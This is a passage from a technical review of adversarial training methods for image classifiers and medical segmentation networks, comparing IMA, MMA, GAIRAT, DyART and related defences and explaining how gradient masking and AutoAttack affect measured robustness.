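| IMA | 88.3% | 65.7% | 65.4% | 89.1% | 73.4% | 34.9% |

On CIFAR-10, IMA was 6.2 points more accurate than MMA on clean images and slightly more robust. AutoAttack lowered IMA's robust accuracy by only 0.3 points compared with 100-step PGD, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the result. In the earlier version's test on only 100 images, IMA had 64% accuracy at 0.5 under the gradient-free SPSA attack.

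IMA's lead over MMA shrank as the attack budget grew. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, it was 5.5 points at 0.1, 4.2 points at 0.3 and 1.8 points at 0.5. On SVHN, the two methods were level at 0.9, the largest budget tested.

The fixed-budget network on SVHN had slightly better clean accuracy than the ordinarily trained network but almost no robustness. Ma and Liang did not explain this result. Half of this baseline's loss comes from clean images, so the network may have been unable to fit the heavily attacked images and lowered its loss by fitting the clean ones.

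On CIFAR-10, IMA took almost the same total time to train as MMA, averaging 270 seconds per pass over 300 passes, compared with 273 for MMA, 654 for fixed-budget training and 49 for ordinary training. However, two thirds of IMA's passes were ordinary training. If those took 49 seconds each, the remaining passes took about 710 seconds each, so IMA's time saving over fixed-budget training came from starting with a trained network. That start may also have improved IMA's clean accuracy, but the comparison does not separate its effect from that of IMA itself.

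### A cap that suits one method

Ma and Liang took the cap of 3 from Ding and colleagues' work and applied it to every method to make the comparison fair, but its effect differed greatly between methods. Fixed-budget training had to resist changes of length 3, six times the length of the largest CIFAR-10 attack in the test (0.5). The cap hardly mattered for IMA, because an estimate that starts at 0.03 and grows by 0.03 per pass needs about 100 passes to reach 3, and IMA training lasted 100 passes. On SVHN, with a step of 0.04 and 60 passes, no estimate could exceed about 2.4.

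The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 100-step PGD. For fixed-budget training, the cap is the budget. The earlier version includes results for other caps and for larger attacks.

| Training | Cap | Clean | Attack of 0.5 | Attack of 1.0 | Attack of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMA | 1 | 89.4% | 65.3% | 37.1% | 17.7% |
| IMA | 3 | 88.1% | 66.1% | 41.1% | 23.1% |
| MMA | 1 | 88.0% | 66.2% | 37.8% | 15.6% |
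| MMA | 2 | 84.2% | 66.0% | 46.1% | 28.6% |
| MMA | 3 | 82.1% | 64.3% | 47.6% | 33.5% |
| Fixed budget | 1 | 83.3% | 66.7% | 46.1% | 26.2% |
| Fixed budget | 2 | 71.1% | 59.8% | 47.9% | 35.4% |

MMA with a cap of 1 matched the accuracy of IMA with a cap of 3 on clean data and against attacks of 0.5. IMA did better against larger attacks, by 3.3 points at 1.0 and 7.5 points at 1.5. When both methods had a cap of 1, they had nearly the same accuracy throughout. MMA's low clean accuracy in the main comparison was therefore largely due to its cap.

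With both methods capped at 3, MMA beat IMA by 6.5 points at an attack size of 1.0 and by 10.4 points at 1.5. Fixed-budget training at 1 also beat every IMA network at 1.0, although its clean accuracy was about 5 points lower than that of IMA with a cap of 3. IMA and the other methods thus made different trade-offs, and the version with AutoAttack tested only the smaller attacks, where IMA's trade-off looks best.

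These results also weaken the case that MMA's estimates are badly wrong. With a cap of 3, MMA made the network more robust to large perturbations than IMA did, so at least part of its lower clean accuracy came with larger margins on test images.

A fixed training budget closer to 0.5 might have been a stronger baseline at that attack size. Paiton and colleagues' network, trained with that budget, had higher clean accuracy than IMA did here, but its design and the attacks on it differed, so this is only weak evidence.

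### Is IMA easier to tune?

Ma and Liang present insensitivity to the cap as one of IMA's advantages. Raising the cap from 1 to 3 lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points for IMA and by 5.9 points for MMA. This insensitivity could save users from training many networks to find a good cap.

Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks, because training often ended before the cap could matter. In the earlier version's SVHN experiment, the step was 2/60, so 60 passes could raise an estimate only to about 2. Caps from 2.0 to 4.5 could therefore hardly have affected training, and their results were nearly identical. The small differences between those networks mostly reflect variation between training runs.

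In practice, the step size and the number of passes do much of what the cap is meant to do. The earlier version shows this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images. The table shows how a network trained with a step of 5/60 performs against 100-step PGD as training proceeds.

| Passes | Largest possible estimate | Clean | Attack of 1 | Attack of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 91.6% | 52.7% | 0.3% |
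| 20 | 1.67 | 90.9% | 66.7% | 8.3% |
| 30 | 2.5 | 89.9% | 69.9% | 20.6% |
| 60 | 5 | 89.0% | 69.6% | 32.4% |

Clean accuracy fell by 2.6 points between the first and last rows, while accuracy against the largest attack rose by 32 points. A single training run therefore produces networks with different trade-offs between clean accuracy and robustness. A user can set a minimum clean accuracy on validation images and keep the last network that meets it. MMA and fixed-budget training would normally need a separate run for each cap or budget.

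The step size still needs some care. On CIFAR-10, very small steps left too little time for the estimates to grow, while larger ones lowered clean accuracy before both clean and robust accuracy levelled off. Ma and Liang chose 0.03 as the best compromise between the two. They write that they tuned the step size on validation images, but they mention the test set in the captions. If the captions are right, the choice gave IMA a slight advantage in the main comparison.

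### COVID-19 scans

Medical images were the main motivation for IMA. Ma and Liang used 2,482 two-dimensional CT images from hospitals in São Paulo, 1,252 from people with COVID-19 and 1,230 from people without it. They set aside 200 images of each kind for testing and 30 of each for validation, and trained an 18-layer residual network on the rest.

They argue that robustness matters here even if nobody attacks the system, because ordinary imaging noise might also cause errors. When they added random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel, 2.75% of the noisy images fooled the normally trained network. They used uniform noise, although real CT noise follows a different distribution, which they could not simulate without details of the scanner.

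For the adversarial tests, they raised the cap to 12 to allow for the larger images. An attack of length 3, spread evenly over one of these images, changes each pixel by about 3.4 on a 0-to-255 scale. The table gives the results for the version with AutoAttack. Only two of AutoAttack's four attacks could run, because the other two need more than two classes.

| Training | Clean | PGD at 3 | AutoAttack (two attacks) at 3 |
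|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Fixed budget of 12 | 97.25% | 13.0% | 8.75% |
| TRADES | 93.75% | 78.25% | 77.5% |
| MMA | 94.25% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| IMA | 94.5% | 90.75% | 90.75% |

IMA and MMA both gave large gains over ordinary training, but the difference between them is too small to be meaningful. Under attack, it is 3 of the 400 test images. Ma and Liang describe their results as averages of three runs, yet every accuracy in their COVID-19 table is an exact multiple of 0.25%. Accuracies from a single run on 400 images would always be multiples of 0.25%, but averages of three runs would rarely all be.

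The poor result for fixed-budget training depends heavily on the budget. The earlier version, which used a different training length and a cap of 30 for IMA and MMA, included a fixed budget of 10:

| Training | Clean | PGD at 3 | PGD at 5 | PGD at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget of 10 | 93.5% | 89.5% | 83.5% | 53.5% |
| Fixed budget of 20 | 95.25% | 20.0% | 21.5% | 22.5% |
| MMA | 89.0% | 84.25% | 80.0% | 57.5% |
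| IMA | 91.25% | 87.75% | 83.25% | 57.0% |

Here the fixed budget of 10 did slightly better than IMA on clean images and against attacks of up to 5, while a budget of 20 failed. Ma and Liang had used IMA's estimated margins to find the budget of 10. They concluded that once a suitable budget was known, fixed-budget training would be good enough for this task and would need much less computation. IMA may therefore be useful for choosing a budget, even where it is not the best final defence.

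### Segmenting medical images

Segmentation labels each pixel of an image, for example as part of an organ or as background. IMA needs to know whether an answer is right or wrong, but a segmentation is usually partly right. Ma and Liang solved this with the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the predicted and true regions:

Dice = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts the pixels that the network correctly includes, FP those that it wrongly includes and FN those that it misses. They count a score above 60% as right and anything else as wrong, because medical researchers often consider scores above 60% good.

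If the true and predicted regions each contain 100 pixels and 70 overlap, the score is 140/(140 + 30 + 30) = 70%. This is above the 60% threshold, so IMA counts the prediction as correct. If an attack reduces the overlap to 55 pixels, the score falls to 55%, below the threshold. IMA then searches for the perturbed image that scores 60% and trains on it.

The researchers tested the method on three collections of MRI scans with nnU-Net, a segmentation network that configures itself for each dataset. The network processes each three-dimensional scan one slice at a time. The table compares IMA with adversarial training that uses a fixed budget. Three budgets were tried on each dataset, and the table includes the one that did best against the largest attack. Each result gives the average Dice score on clean images, then under 100-step PGD.

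| Organ | Scans: training, validation, test | Attack size | Ordinary | Best fixed budget | IMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 16, 1, 3 | 15 | 79.6%, 1.6% | 66.8%, 53.4% | 89.7%, 72.0% |
| Hippocampus | 208, 17, 35 | 10 | 75.3%, 0.2% | 68.7%, 44.5% | 76.1%, 51.4% |
| Prostate | 25, 2, 5 | 40 | 74.2%, 4.8% | 61.6%, 30.6% | 82.4%, 65.7% |

IMA had the highest score in every comparison, even on clean images. Ma and Liang suggest that its training examples reduced overfitting, since the datasets are small. The threshold may also have helped. IMA counts a slice that the network segments poorly as wrong and trains on it without an attack, while fixed-budget training attacks every slice from the start.

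The heart results rest on only three test scans and the prostate results on only five. Each scan supplies many slices, but slices from one scan resemble each other, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of separate patients would. In the larger hippocampus test, IMA's gain on clean images was only 0.8 points. Under attack, it still beat the best fixed budget by a substantial 6.9 points.

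Ma and Liang also tuned IMA more carefully than the other methods in the comparison, searching for its step size and cap on the validation scans. The heart dataset had only one validation scan. They left out MMA and other adaptive methods because these would have needed major changes to work on segmentation. AutoAttack's official code handles only classifiers, so the segmentation results have no comparable check for gradient masking.

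Differences in test conditions are a wider problem in medical imaging. In *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that the field lacked a unified and fair way to measure defences, so they built a benchmark of adversarial training methods. They also warn that small, unbalanced datasets increase the risk of overfitting, which makes results from a few scans harder to generalise.

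### Later versions of the idea

The 60% threshold limits IMA to tasks with an agreed standard for a good answer. Ma and Liang chose medical images for segmentation partly because other images have no such standard. Later work on medical imaging instead defines the margin through the loss, so a program can adapt the perturbation to each image in any task with a suitable loss function.

In 2023, the same researchers introduced adaptive margin evolution, a successor to IMA for classification. It keeps IMA's gradual expansion but adjusts the step size automatically, which removes the setting that largely determined how far IMA's estimates could grow.

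## Should every training example get a larger margin?

MMA and IMA try to enlarge the margin of every image that the network classifies correctly, up to a cap. Other researchers treat images close to the decision boundary differently. Some give these images more weight in training, because the network is easiest to fool on them. Others make smaller changes to them, because a large change can turn them into something that really belongs to another class. On the whole, the evidence favours smaller changes over heavier weights. In one experiment, networks became more robust when training left out the hardest images.

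### Giving vulnerable images more weight

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (GAIRAT), used the same budget for every image but multiplied each image's loss by a weight. They argued that networks lack the capacity to treat all adversarial examples equally. Networks that could easily fit every clean CIFAR-10 training image still made errors on adversarial ones after 100 epochs, and making the networks much larger reduced these errors only modestly.

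As training continued, the networks resisted attacks on more and more of the training images. Zhang and colleagues argued that these images then outweigh the vulnerable ones during training, and that this leads to robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy keeps rising on training images but falls on test images.

GAIRAT judges how close an image is to the boundary by counting the PGD steps it survives. If it survives κ of K steps, its weight is

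w = ½(1 + tanh(λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K))),

where λ shifts the curve. The program then rescales the weights in each batch so that they add up to 1. With ten steps and λ = 0, the weights before rescaling are:

| Steps survived | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.002 | 0.00005 |

An image that survives all ten steps hardly counts, so little in the loss stops its margin from shrinking again.

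On a wide residual network at 8/255, GAIRAT raised accuracy under twenty-step PGD from 52.0% to 57.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 86.9% to 85.8%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that GAIRAT did less well against some other attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) re-tested it.

### Measuring closeness with probabilities

In *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) blamed GAIRAT's weakness on the step count. For one image, plain PGD failed to fool the network in 50 steps, but a version with momentum and a better choice of step size succeeded in about 15. GAIRAT would have treated this vulnerable image as safe. The count also takes only a few values, so images with the same count can differ greatly in how vulnerable they are.

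Their alternative, the probabilistic margin, is the probability of the true class minus the highest probability of any other class:

PM = p_y − max over j ≠ y of p_j.

It is zero at the decision boundary and negative for a misclassified image. It can be computed for the clean image or the attacked one, and the attacked version worked slightly better. A third version measures how far the true class's probability has fallen when the attack first succeeds. The weight is

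w = 1 / (1 + exp(γ(PM − b))),

where γ sets how sharply the weight falls as PM rises and b sets where it falls.

The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 for an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. MART is a form of adversarial training that treats correctly classified and misclassified images differently.

| Underlying method | No reweighting | Weights from step counts | Weights from probabilistic margins |
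|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 44.9% | 36.3% | 44.1% |
| MART | 48.4% | 46.0% | 47.2% |
| TRADES | 48.1% | 44.4% | 50.6% |

Probabilistic margins did better than step counts in every row, but they improved on unweighted training only with TRADES. The strength of the weighting may explain part of this. For TRADES and MART, Wang, Liu and colleagues set γ to 2 and b to 0, so the largest possible weight is about seven times the smallest. For ordinary adversarial training, they set γ to 10 and b to −0.5, which allows a ratio of more than three million to one.

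The gain with TRADES disappeared when Xu and colleagues trained a larger network with the defences. TRADES scored 50.1% under AutoAttack with probabilistic margins and 54.3% without them. GAIRAT scored 38.2%, compared with 53.2% for standard adversarial training.

Rescaling all the logits changes the probabilistic margin, as well as the loss gradient, without moving the decision boundary. Two images can therefore have the same probabilistic margin but require changes of very different sizes to fool the network.

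### Making smaller changes near the boundary

Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, argued that a fixed budget can be too large for some images. They give the example of a CIFAR-10 bird that a change of 8/255 can turn into an image of a deer. A network that labels everything within this budget "bird" will misclassify some real deer. Other images are far from any other class and could have a larger budget without causing such errors.

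Their method stores a budget for each image and updates it once per epoch:

1. Attack the image with a budget one step larger than the stored one. If the attack fails, choose the larger budget.
2. If it succeeds, attack with the stored budget. If this attack fails, keep the stored budget.
3. If both attacks succeed, choose a budget one step smaller.
4. Store a weighted average of the old budget and the chosen one.

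The method trains on misclassified images without attacking them. It begins with several epochs at a uniform budget, because an untrained network's random predictions would quickly shrink all the budgets. IMA later used a similar gradual search, but starts close to zero and looks for the boundary point itself.

The table compares the method with fixed-budget training under 1,000-step PGD. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

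| Dataset and network | Attack budget | Fixed training budget | Adaptive training budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 83.2%, 42.4% | 87.3%, 41.2% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 55.1%, 19.9% | 63.9%, 17.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 8/255 | 51.0%, 49.1% | 62.7%, 54.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 16/255 | 51.0%, 35.8% | 62.7%, 22.7% |

Clean accuracy rose in every case. On CIFAR-10, robustness fell only slightly, but on ImageNet the adaptive network was much weaker against the largest attack. The fixed budget there was 16/255, so the comparison favours fixed-budget training against attacks of that size and adaptive training against smaller ones. The ImageNet attacks also aimed at one randomly chosen wrong class, which makes them easier to resist. Balaji and colleagues used only PGD, so they did not test robustness to AutoAttack.

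They also found that many of the images with small budgets were ambiguous to a person, and that a change of 16/255 made them look like another class.

Friendly adversarial training uses the same perturbation budget for every example but stops the attack at the first misclassification or a few steps later, whereas ordinary PGD keeps raising the loss. The network therefore trains on examples that it only just misclassifies. Formally, the attack looks for the perturbation with the lowest loss among those that make the network score a wrong class above the correct one by at least a set amount.

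In tests by Wang, Liu and colleagues, this raised a wide network's clean accuracy from 87.8% to 89.7% but lowered its accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.5% to 47.5%. Zhang and colleagues note that customised adversarial training also takes account of when the network makes a mistake. It adapts both the size of the change and the label to each image.

A method can change an example's weight, the size of the attack on it, or both. MMA, for instance, uses small changes for images near the boundary and leaves images with large margins out of its boundary loss, which gives vulnerable images a larger share of that loss.

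Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and identified the correctly classified images that an attack of only 0.8/255 could fool. Reducing the training attack on these images to 0.8/255, or to zero, hardly affected robustness, and a suitable reduction improved clean accuracy. Reducing the attack on the other images greatly weakened the network. This suggests that full-strength attacks on the most vulnerable images achieve little in training, although the group is narrowly defined and, if it is small, changing the attack on it would have a limited effect in any case.

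### Can a margin be too large?

A network needs a margin only slightly larger than 8/255 to resist attacks of that size. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, found that adversarial training pushes the decision boundary farther than necessary along some attack directions. This can put inputs from another class on the wrong side of the boundary, which lowers clean accuracy.

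Their remedy adds "helper" examples to training. If an attack changes an image x by δ, the helper example is x + 2δ, and its label is the class that a separate, normally trained network gives to x + δ. *Improving Adversarial Robustness* describes the resulting loss as the TRADES loss with an extra term.

Suppose an image of a cat lies at 0 on a line, the budget is 8, and a normally trained network classifies the point at 8 as a dog. Adversarial training trains a new network to label that point "cat", but the boundary may move out as far as 20. The helper example at 16 has the label "dog", so it pulls the boundary back to between 8 and 16. The network can still resist the attack, and it mislabels fewer dogs as cats.

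Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli reported a notable improvement in clean accuracy without losing robustness. Their code repository, *Helper-based Adversarial Training*, lists an 18-layer residual network with 84.9% clean accuracy and 49.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. A network of the same type that Wang, Liu and colleagues trained with TRADES scored 84.0% and 48.1%, but differences in training could account for gaps this small.

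*Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that more images get excessive margins as the training budget grows. The problem is worst near the boundary, where the altered images can land among clean images of another class. Balaji and colleagues described the same difficulty with the bird and the deer.

### When one margin grows and another shrinks

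Even if every image should have a larger margin, a single update may not be able to enlarge them all. Xu and colleagues found that a step of adversarial training moved the boundary closer to more than a quarter of the vulnerable images in a batch (see the section on MMA). They call this "conflicting dynamics". Their method, Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART), is designed to prioritise images with small margins when such conflicts occur.

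Suppose an update would shrink a small margin by 0.1 and enlarge a large one by 0.2. If both images count equally, the update lowers the training loss, because the total margin grows by 0.1. If the image with the small margin counts three times as much, its weighted decrease of 0.3 exceeds the other image's increase of 0.2, so the update raises the training loss.

DyART creates this preference with an exponential cost. For an image with margin R, the cost is

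h(R) = exp(−αR)/α if R < r₀, and zero otherwise.

The slope of this curve has size exp(−αR), so the same increase in margin lowers the cost more when the margin is small. Images with margins above r₀ add nothing to this cost. The full loss is the cross-entropy on clean images plus λ times the average cost. Training starts with ten epochs of cross-entropy alone so that the network classifies enough images correctly.

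On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues set α to 3 and r₀ to 16/255. With margins in the same units as r₀, the exponential's slope falls only from 1 at the boundary to 0.83 at the cutoff, so it gives small margins only slightly more weight than larger ones. The exponential shape may therefore matter less than the cutoff and dividing by the slope of the logit margin, which MMA does not do.

Finding the nearest boundary point is the expensive part. DyART uses a version of the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), which repeatedly moves to a linear estimate of the boundary while staying close to the original image. The ordinary version needs the derivatives of every class's logit at each step. DyART avoids this with a "soft" boundary, where the following quantity is zero:

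f_y(x) − (1/β) log Σ_{j ≠ y} exp(βf_j(x)).

This is MMA's smooth loss with its sign reversed and an extra setting, β, which equals 1 in MMA. It needs only one backward pass. The soft boundary approaches the real one as β grows. If the true class has a logit of 2 and nine rivals have logits of 0, the formula gives −0.20 at β = 1, as if the image had already crossed the boundary. DyART uses β = 5, which gives 1.56, closer to the true logit margin of 2.

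In a test on one batch, the share of the most vulnerable images whose margins shrank fell from 29.2% to 15.3% with DyART. The table gives the AutoAttack accuracies that Xu and colleagues reported for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.7% | 79.1% | 71.2% | 53.2% | 16.1% |
| TRADES | 82.9% | 77.7% | 70.7% | 54.3% | 21.6% |
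| MMA | 83.2% | 74.2% | 64.4% | 44.0% | 13.8% |
| DyART | 85.6% | 79.2% | 71.7% | 54.7% | 20.8% |

DyART was far more robust than MMA, but its lead over the best other method was at most half a point at the three smaller budgets. Its main advantage over TRADES was in clean accuracy, which was 2.6 points higher. On Tiny-ImageNet, it had the highest clean accuracy (49.7%) and the highest robust accuracy at 8/255 (18.0%). With extra CIFAR-10 training images from a generative model, it reached 93.7% clean accuracy and 63.9% robust accuracy at 8/255.

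### Which parts of DyART matter?

DyART differs from Elsayed and colleagues' large-margin loss in several ways. Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, added some of these differences to the older loss to see which helped. They used a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

They tested each network with AutoAttack and with APGD-CE, an improved PGD attack on the cross-entropy loss that is also one of AutoAttack's four components. For each type of run, the table shows the one they selected for its accuracy under APGD-CE.

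| Training | Clean | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.24% | 0% | 0% |
| Large-margin loss | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| With warm-up | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
| With warm-up and exponential cost, λ = 25 | 85.15% | 26.78% | 0% |
| With warm-up and exponential cost, λ = 1,000 | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| With FAB distances | 85.24% | 5.40% | 0% |
| With FAB distances and soft boundary | 85.26% | 25.70% | 0% |
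| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

The version of the large-margin loss that scored 49.26% under APGD-CE had almost no robustness to the full AutoAttack, a strong sign of gradient masking. One possible cause is that the older loss treats the slope as a constant, which can inflate the logits until a cross-entropy attack has almost no gradient to follow.

Brooks and colleagues concluded that warm-up and the exponential cost help, that a more accurate distance need not help, and that an accurate derivative of the margin with respect to the weights greatly improves robustness. The evidence for warm-up and the exponential cost comes almost entirely from the APGD-CE attack. The exponential cost gave no improvement at λ = 25. Robustness jumped when they raised λ to 1,000, but they did not test the original loss at that value.

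Their conclusion about the margin's derivative fits the theory, since this derivative describes how an update moves the boundary. However, DyART combines it with warm-up, the exponential cost, FAB and the soft boundary, and no row shows the effect of adding the derivative alone. The choice of run also mattered, since the DyART network with the best clean validation accuracy scored 84.89% on clean test images but only 0.01% under AutoAttack. An accurate derivative therefore did not guarantee robustness.

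Brooks and colleagues used one dataset and one architecture, chosen to save computation. They also simplified both methods, applying the large-margin loss only at the input and only to the highest-scoring rival class, and leaving out DyART's weight averaging. Xu and colleagues' wide network was much more robust, at 54.7%, so the size of each effect may not carry over to other networks.

### Images that are too hard to learn

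In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that removing the hardest training images made a network more robust. They ranked the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images by how often networks misclassified them during training, then removed either the hardest or the easiest 10,000. The result for the hardest images is the opposite of what we would expect if vulnerable images were the most useful ones for training.

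| Training images removed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 51.8% |
| Easiest 10,000 | 87.3% | 49.7% |
| Hardest 10,000 | 84.7% | 53.4% |

GAIRAT would tend to give these hard images the largest weights, since an image that the network already misclassifies needs no attack steps to fool it. The results suggest that this weighting can make a network less robust, although difficulty here refers to past mistakes rather than measured distance to the boundary.

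Lee and colleagues attribute the harm to memorisation. Networks could reach 100% robust accuracy on the hardest 5,000 images when these were in the training set, but scored about 0% on them when they were left out. Networks were fairly robust on easy images even without training on them. Replacing the labels of the hardest 5,000 images with random ones hardly changed robust accuracy on the test set, so their correct labels had added little.

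The difficulty of the training images mattered much more under adversarial training than under normal training. Networks trained normally on only the hardest 10,000 images reached 77.6% clean accuracy, compared with 78.5% for the easiest 10,000. With adversarial training, the hardest images gave 19.9% clean accuracy and a below-chance 8.7% robust accuracy, while the easiest gave 61.6% and 39.6%.

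Lee and colleagues also proved, for a simplified two-class problem, that adding hard examples lowers robust accuracy. The proof assumes that hard examples contain no features that stay reliable under attack, so its relevance to real images depends heavily on how well they fit that assumption. The results from training only on hard images support the assumption, but there is probably no sharp line between hard and ordinary images. Removing up to the hardest 20% of examples improved robustness, but the gain started to shrink when more were removed.

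To avoid choosing a cutoff, they proposed difficulty proportional label smoothing, which gives harder images a lower target probability for their true class. If the chosen minimum is 0.7, the easiest image keeps a target of 1 and the hardest gets 0.7, with the remaining 0.3 shared equally among the other nine classes. An image of medium difficulty gets 0.85.

The table shows their results at 8/255 for a wide residual network under Adaptive Auto Attack, which adapts its starting points. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

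| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.2%, 51.8% | 62.9%, 27.4% | 93.0%, 35.2% |
| Hardest 10% removed | 86.4%, 52.6% | 62.3%, 28.1% | 92.7%, 40.9% |
| Same smoothing for all images | 87.0%, 52.0% | 63.0%, 27.7% | 92.7%, 38.4% |
| Smoothing by difficulty | 87.1%, 54.0% | 63.0%, 29.3% | 92.9%, 42.0% |

Smoothing by difficulty kept almost all the clean accuracy and was the most robust on each dataset. It also raised TRADES from 54.1% to 55.2% on CIFAR-10. Testing only with plain PGD would have exaggerated the benefit on SVHN, where accuracy rose from 52.9% to 76.5% under PGD but only from 35.2% to 42.0% under the stronger attack.

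## Which of these defences fail under stronger attacks?

In 2020, Croce and Hein re-tested published defences with AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, local linearity regularisation kept all of its claimed robustness, while CURE lost about 3 percentage points and MMA about 6. Bilateral adversarial training, which aims for small input gradients, lost about half of its claimed robustness in one version and 60% in another. Later tests exposed similar failures in GAIRAT and in two gradient-based defences from 2025 and 2026. Most of these defences had looked strong against attacks that maximise the cross-entropy loss, but those attacks can fail to find an adversarial example even when one is close.

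### How a small gradient can hide an error

Methods that shrink gradients are prone to gradient masking, in which misleading gradients hide existing adversarial examples. Training can shrink the gradient by flattening the loss around an image without moving the decision boundary farther away.

Wang and Zhang (*Bilateral Adversarial Training*, 2019) measured the squared length of the input gradient on CIFAR-10 test images. Among correctly classified images, it averaged 23.6 in an ordinary network and 0.4 in an adversarially trained one. They inferred that small gradients may make a network robust, because a gradient attack would then be likely to fail however many steps it took. But a gradient attack would also fail on a network that merely masks its gradients. Even in the ordinary network, the squared gradient length was only 3 × 10⁻³² for one image, and ordinary networks have almost no robustness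 to PGD.

A small gradient does not necessarily stop an ℓ∞ PGD attack, because the attack uses only the signs of the gradient's entries. The attack fails if the entries are so small that the computer rounds them to zero, as happened with the rescaled logits described earlier. It can also fail if the loss is so flat or jagged near the image that the signs there poorly predict how the loss changes farther away.

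Testing a defence only against a weak attack can be misleading. Wang and Zhang trained one network on FGSM examples without random starts, and it correctly classified 55.2% of clean images, 99.1% of images attacked with FGSM and 0% of images attacked with seven-step PGD. They attributed the 99.1% to label leaking, in which the network learns to infer the right label from the attacker's change to the image.

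### Accurate gradients can still miss an error

Cross-entropy can also misdirect an attack even when the gradients are accurate. Robey (2024) points out in the doctoral thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* that a high loss does not guarantee an error. With ten classes, a network can give the true class a probability just above 10% and every other class slightly less, and still be right with a loss of about 2.3. If it gives the true class just under 50% and one rival just over 50%, it is wrong, but its loss is only about 0.69. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would therefore select the correctly classified case over the misclassified one.

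*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, the 2023 paper on which Robey based this part of the thesis, gives an example with a linear classifier. The classifier takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and has three classes with the logits −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. At the point (0, −1), the logits are 1, 0 and 0, and the first class is correct. The attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 0.8.

| Attacker's aim | Best change | New logits | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
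|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest cross-entropy | (0, 0.8) | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.97 | Class 1, correct |
| Highest lead for one rival | (0.57, 0.57) | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | 0.92 | Class 3, wrong |

Increasing x₁ raises one rival's logit but lowers the other's by the same amount. Cross-entropy depends on both rivals' logits, so it increases more when the attack lowers the true class's logit alone. The exact margin is 1/√2, or about 0.71, so an adversarial example exists within the budget. The attack finds this example if it takes each wrong class in turn and maximises that class's logit minus the true class's.

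### Checks for false robustness

In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner published *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. As Wang and Zhang summarise it, the study showed that many defences relied on gradient masking, and that multi-step adversarial training was the best defence at the time. Carlini and colleagues followed in 2019 with guidelines for testing defences. Researchers now commonly use several checks:

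- **Gradient-free attacks** use only the network's outputs. They have less information than a white-box attack, so if they fool the network more often, the white-box attack has probably failed.
- **Transfer attacks** use adversarial examples made against another network, and the same reasoning applies. Wang and Zhang's FGSM-trained network scored 99.1% under direct FGSM but only 56.2% on transferred FGSM examples.
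- **Larger budgets** should never raise accuracy, because they allow every change that a smaller budget allows. At a budget of half the pixel range, an attacker can turn every image the same grey, so accuracy on ten equally common classes should be no higher than 10%.

A defence can pass all these checks and still be weak. Croce and Hein found that even researchers who tried to follow the guidelines sometimes overestimated robustness. They wanted a minimum test that would work on any defence without adjustment.

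### AutoAttack's four parts

AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail:

1. **APGD on cross-entropy.** APGD is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget and halves them if fewer than 75% of recent steps have raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving. It then restarts from the best point found. Ordinary PGD depends heavily on a step size that the user chooses.
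2. **Targeted APGD on a ratio of logits.** This uses the ratio described earlier, which rescaling the logits does not change, in a form aimed at one wrong class at a time. It tries the nine wrong classes with the highest logits.
3. **Targeted FAB.** This looks for the smallest change that causes an error. It uses the gradients of the logits and not of the loss, so it often works where the loss is flat.
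4. **Square Attack.** This makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses no gradients and evaluates the network up to 5,000 times per image.

Each attack failed badly on some networks. The targeted ratio attack was the most reliable, never leaving accuracy more than 12 points higher than the best attack did. The largest gap was 89 points for APGD on cross-entropy and 59 points for FAB. One defence made the network's outputs jump as the input changed. FAB found no adversarial examples for this defence and left accuracy at 79.3%, but Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.4%.

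Targeting each wrong class separately made the ratio attack more effective, particularly against MMA. MMA's CIFAR-10 network had 50.3% accuracy under the untargeted version and 41.7% under the targeted one.

### Claimed and re-tested accuracy

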